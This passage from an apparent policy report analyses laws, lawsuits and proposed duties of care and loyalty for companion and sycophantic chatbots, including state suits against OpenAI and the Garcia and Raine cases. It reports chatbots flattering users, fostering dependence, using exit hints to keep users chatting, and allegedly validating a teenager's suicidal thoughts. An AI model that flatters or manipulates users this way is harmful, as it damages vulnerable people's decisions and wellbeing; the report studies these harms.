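JCOTS also suggests that chatbots should limit sycophancy by default, and that users should have to create an account and ask for the more intimate versions. Users who prefer flattery would then have to choose it actively, which is one of Allcott and Sunstein's conditions for trusting a preference. But the default would protect the baker only if it also covered which facts the chatbot mentions.

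Article 5 of the EU's AI Act also applies to adults. A system breaks its rule on manipulation only if it impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that talks someone out of treatment could meet that test. A chatbot that drops a hint when users say goodbye, which kept them for an extra 82 seconds in the experiment, probably would not, even if millions of people lost that much time every night.

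### Bans and special rules for children

The case for age bans is that children can't yet judge what is good for them. New York's S 9051 applies such a ban to companion chatbots as a class, and Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that the vote was unanimous. The KIDS Act, a much milder bill in Congress, would require chatbots talking to minors to disclose that they aren't human, offer crisis resources and remind the minors to take a break after three hours.

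The KIDS Act has passed the House of Representatives but faces resistance in the Senate. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, covering chatbots and addictive design. Several senators had called the House's package "toothless". Another Senate bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, responds partly to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

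Lawmakers have focused on children partly because of federal policy, not only because of evidence that children are at greater risk. A presidential order of December 2025 discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety, and JCOTS says that several states concentrated on minors for that reason. JCOTS found documented harm to both adults and minors, but little research on minors.

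Australia's code for protecting children focuses on what a service might display, such as pornography or material about self-harm, and Fraser and colleagues found few rules in it about relationships. A chatbot that never produced such material could still encourage attachment by begging a 14-year-old not to log off. The code is stronger on supervision, because companies must take complaints, employ safety staff and report to the regulator every year. Websites that distribute AI models are also covered, and must require their customers to comply.

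ITIF argues that many of the American bills copy ineffective approaches from social media, including age verification and blanket bans, and that companies would find it hard to follow dozens of different state laws. A single federal law would solve that problem, but some children could have less protection if it overrode stricter state laws.

### What governments allege in court

Governments have also used laws that existed before chatbots. These laws mostly concern deception, professional licences and privacy, so officials have to describe the harm in those terms.

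On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. The main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. The states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida had sued in June on similar grounds. The courts have yet to rule on these allegations.

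By claiming deception, the states argue in effect that users would have chosen differently if OpenAI had been honest about its product. This treats flattery as what the first section calls hidden quality. If the states win, OpenAI may have to change its advertising and warnings, which would do little for people who already know that ChatGPT flatters them. Courts can also order changes to a product, which could help those users too.

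Other officials have relied on other laws. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI used addictive design to hook minors. Pennsylvania's medical board sued the same company over a character that presented itself as a psychiatrist. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million. According to *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026), the authority found that Luka had no valid legal basis for processing users' data, gave them inadequate privacy notices and did not check their ages. None of these violations depends on whether Replika helped or harmed its users.

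The US Federal Trade Commission has so far asked for information. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test the safety of chatbots that act as companions, how they limit the effects on children, and how they make money from engagement. The answers could show whether companies knew that a feature kept people talking without making them better off, though the inquiry is not an accusation.

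### Garcia and Raine

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14 after a long romantic exchange with one of the app's characters. She alleged that the app's design was defective and had contributed to his death.

An important question in the case was whether a chatbot is a product. Under product liability law, a company can owe damages for a defective design even if it was careful. Courts have usually refused to apply this rule to ideas. In 1991, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by readers who had fallen ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, holding that the book's contents were not a product.

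In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's case to go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also kept Google and the app's two founders in the case, according to Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what caused Setzer's death. Google and Character.AI settled the case in January 2026, before a jury had decided it.

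Flattery is hard to place on either side of the judge's line. "Your plan is outstanding" is an opinion, like a sentence in a book, but using a training method that makes a chatbot praise almost every plan is a design choice, and the company could have used a different one.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI released GPT-4o without adequate safety testing. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says that the chatbot urged him more than a hundred times to seek help and that he broke the company's terms of use. *Are We Still Rational Actors?* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes Garcia's case as mainly about predatory design and the Raines' as mainly about neglect of safety.

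Many similar suits followed. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. Coordination puts the cases before one judge but does not decide their merits. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to psychological decline. *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists a case brought by Brooks, the man who came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

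By December 2026, the number of coordinated cases had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published on 1 December, treats whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible as an open question.

California's two tests for a defective design would treat flattery differently. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, so a user who expects flattery may have no claim. Under the second, a product is defective if the benefits of its design do not outweigh the risks, taking into account whether a safer design was feasible. A plaintiff could point to an equally useful version of the chatbot that flattered less. The second test suits an internality better because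 it doesn't require the user to have been surprised. Plaintiffs would still have to prove that the design caused the harm, which is difficult when someone was already unwell or, like the baker, already hopeful.

### What the social media cases add

Social media companies have faced the same argument about products that people choose to use. *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) recounts that a state court in Los Angeles dismissed the product-liability claims against them in October 2023 but let negligence claims continue, which require a plaintiff to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. The court sent three cases to trial in November 2025, Atkins (2025) reports in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*. In March 2026, the jury in the first case found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman, K.G.M., $6 million in total.

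The verdict matters for chatbots because the jury held the companies responsible for the design of their apps even though K.G.M. had used them willingly and could see every feature she complained about. But the decision doesn't bind other juries. K.G.M. had also started using the apps as a child, and a jury would probably have less sympathy for an adult who stays up late with an AI companion.

Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects websites from liability for what other people post. Social media companies argued that it covered the claims against them, but the Los Angeles court repeatedly rejected that argument for claims about design. The argument may be even weaker for chatbot companies, because their own products write the replies.

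### A duty of care and a duty of loyalty

Lawsuits about specific deaths do not address most of the harm described in this report, which is small for each person and hard to trace. Several scholars therefore propose placing a continuing duty on companies.

Fraser and colleagues propose a general duty of care that would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. A checklist of banned features would not be enough, because a company could follow it and find another way to encourage dependence. Companies would object that they couldn't tell in advance what the duty required, and Fraser and colleagues accept that the pressure for specific rules is strong. Britain set out to create a broad duty for online platforms but ended up with fairly specific rules, and a platform that follows them is protected. Fraser and colleagues would let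 regulators and companies develop guidance together, but following it would not prove that a company had met its duty.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* proposes a fiduciary duty that goes further, because a company could breach it without harming anyone. A trustee who invests a client's money in a business she partly owns has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because her own interests influenced the decision. Similarly, a company that designs its chatbot to increase retention at users' expense has a conflict of interest whether or not anyone can prove an injury.

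The paper applies this to three kinds of measurement that a company might train on:

- Signals that track benefit to users create no conflict.
- Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company knows that the ratings mislead it and does nothing because a correction would reduce engagement.
- Measures of engagement tied to retention or revenue create a direct conflict.

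Suppose a company tests a less flattering chatbot. After a month, 17% of its users regret a decision they discussed with it, compared with 20% for the old version, but more of them cancel their subscriptions. The company keeps the old version to protect its revenue. In an ordinary negligence case, a baker who used the old version and lost her shop would have to prove that the company's choice caused the loss. Under a duty of loyalty, the company's own records could be enough to prove a breach.

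A company would have to remove such a conflict if it could. If it couldn't, it would have to keep the conflict from affecting its decisions, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the chatbot's behaviour, and by letting outsiders review its training. If that failed too, it would have to stop the conflicted activity. Presumably it could then no longer train on retention, though it could still sell the chatbot.

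The paper's duty of care would also require companies to look for harm that builds up too slowly for users to notice. A company that could detect such harm and chose not to look would be in breach. But looking for it means watching users' conversations more closely, and the paper acknowledges that this gives the company more power over them. The duty of candour would require notice before major changes. OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o without a transition in August 2025 would probably have breached this duty, while the two weeks' notice it gave in 2026 might have met it.

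Loyalty is harder to define when users ask for flattery. If a man asks a chatbot to tell him that his novel is brilliant, it isn't clear whether loyalty means doing so or mentioning that the plot makes no sense. A trustee's success can be measured in money, but there is no agreed measure of a chatbot user's interests. The fiduciary account partly avoids this problem by having judges assess the company's reasons instead of each reply. But a judge still has to know what the user's interests are to decide whether the company put revenue ahead of them, and that requires some estimate of v, the product's true value to the user.

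The duty would therefore work best when a company's own data showed that users regretted what it was selling them. It would work worst for a user who has thought it over and still wants praise, because giving him praise looks loyal even if the company profits from it.

Critics of earlier proposals to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries, notably Lina Khan and David Pozen in 2019, raised other problems. They argued that a company that makes its money from users' attention may be unable to serve both its users and its business interests, that courts may be unable to supervise duties to millions of people, and that calling companies fiduciaries may reassure people and so discourage stronger regulation. To address these problems, the new proposal would cover only long-term relationships with AI assistants and would supplement regulation instead of replacing it. This addresses the concern about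 discouraging regulation better than the concern about court supervision.

Bernstein, whose plan for approval and recalls is described in the comparison of remedies, would make regulation depend on a product's effect on health. American regulators currently treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for medical use. Makers of companion apps don't, so their apps aren't regulated as medical devices. She argues that a company can't give up addictive features alone because it would lose users to competitors that kept them. A rule that applied to every company would remove that risk.

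### Free speech

American companies can argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies as speech. In Garcia's case, Judge Conway was not prepared to accept, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed Character Technologies to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The argument therefore involves the interests of adults who want an affectionate chatbot, as well as the company's.

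Whether a law survives a court challenge may depend on what it regulates. In 2011, the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children. In 2025, it upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check users' ages. A ban on companion chatbots for minors does not closely match either case, because many of the conversations it would prevent are neither sexual nor violent.

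One reply to the objection is that a law can regulate what a product does without regulating the views it expresses. A rule that users must be able to leave easily applies whatever they are discussing. Courts also tend to accept requirements to disclose plain facts, such as that a chatbot isn't human. A general rule against flattery is harder to defend, because officials would have to judge what the chatbot says. American lawmakers may therefore find it easiest to adopt the measures that do least to reduce flattery.

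Another reply relies on the relationship between speaker and listener. Lawyers and doctors give advice in words, yet clients and patients can sue them if the advice is negligent or serves the adviser's own interests. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that governments can similarly regulate digital companies that people have to trust. His argument would support a duty of loyalty for a chatbot that gives personal advice, but less clearly for one that plays a fictional character.

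The attorneys general can avoid much of this dispute by suing over OpenAI's claims about safety, since the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising.

### Whether any of this has changed behaviour

Companies have changed their products since the lawsuits began. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors. OpenAI introduced parental controls that can alert a parent if a child seems to be in acute distress. It also introduced a system that moves severely distressed users to less emotive models. Fraser and colleagues consider OpenAI's measures the most sophisticated attempt so far to deal with harmful relationships, but note that outsiders can't check how well they work or force the company to keep them.

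The timing of the changes suggests that legal pressure played a part, but bad publicity could also explain them, and both companies made them before California's law took effect. It is also unclear whether users are better off, since teenagers who left Character.AI may have moved to an app with fewer safeguards.

There is no published evidence that the New York or California laws have reduced flattery, dependence or time spent with chatbots. California's annual reports, which start in July 2027, will give the number of referrals to crisis services. Even a large rise would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that more users were in distress, that companies had become better at noticing it, or that they were sending more people to crisis lines by mistake.

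JCOTS accepts that there is little evidence linking particular design features to harm across the population. It still recommends legislation, arguing that voluntary promises achieved little in the case of social media and that a lack of public data delayed action. Its proposals would require companies to report harmful incidents and users' complaints, and the legislature would review the results after a year.

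Because 16 states have different laws, researchers could in principle compare users in states that require reminders with users in states that don't. The comparison will fail if companies make the same changes in every state to save trouble. Congress could also remove the differences between state laws. The SAFE BOTs Act, a House bill, would fund a four-year study of chatbots and children's mental health, but it would also block states from passing their own laws on the matters it covers.
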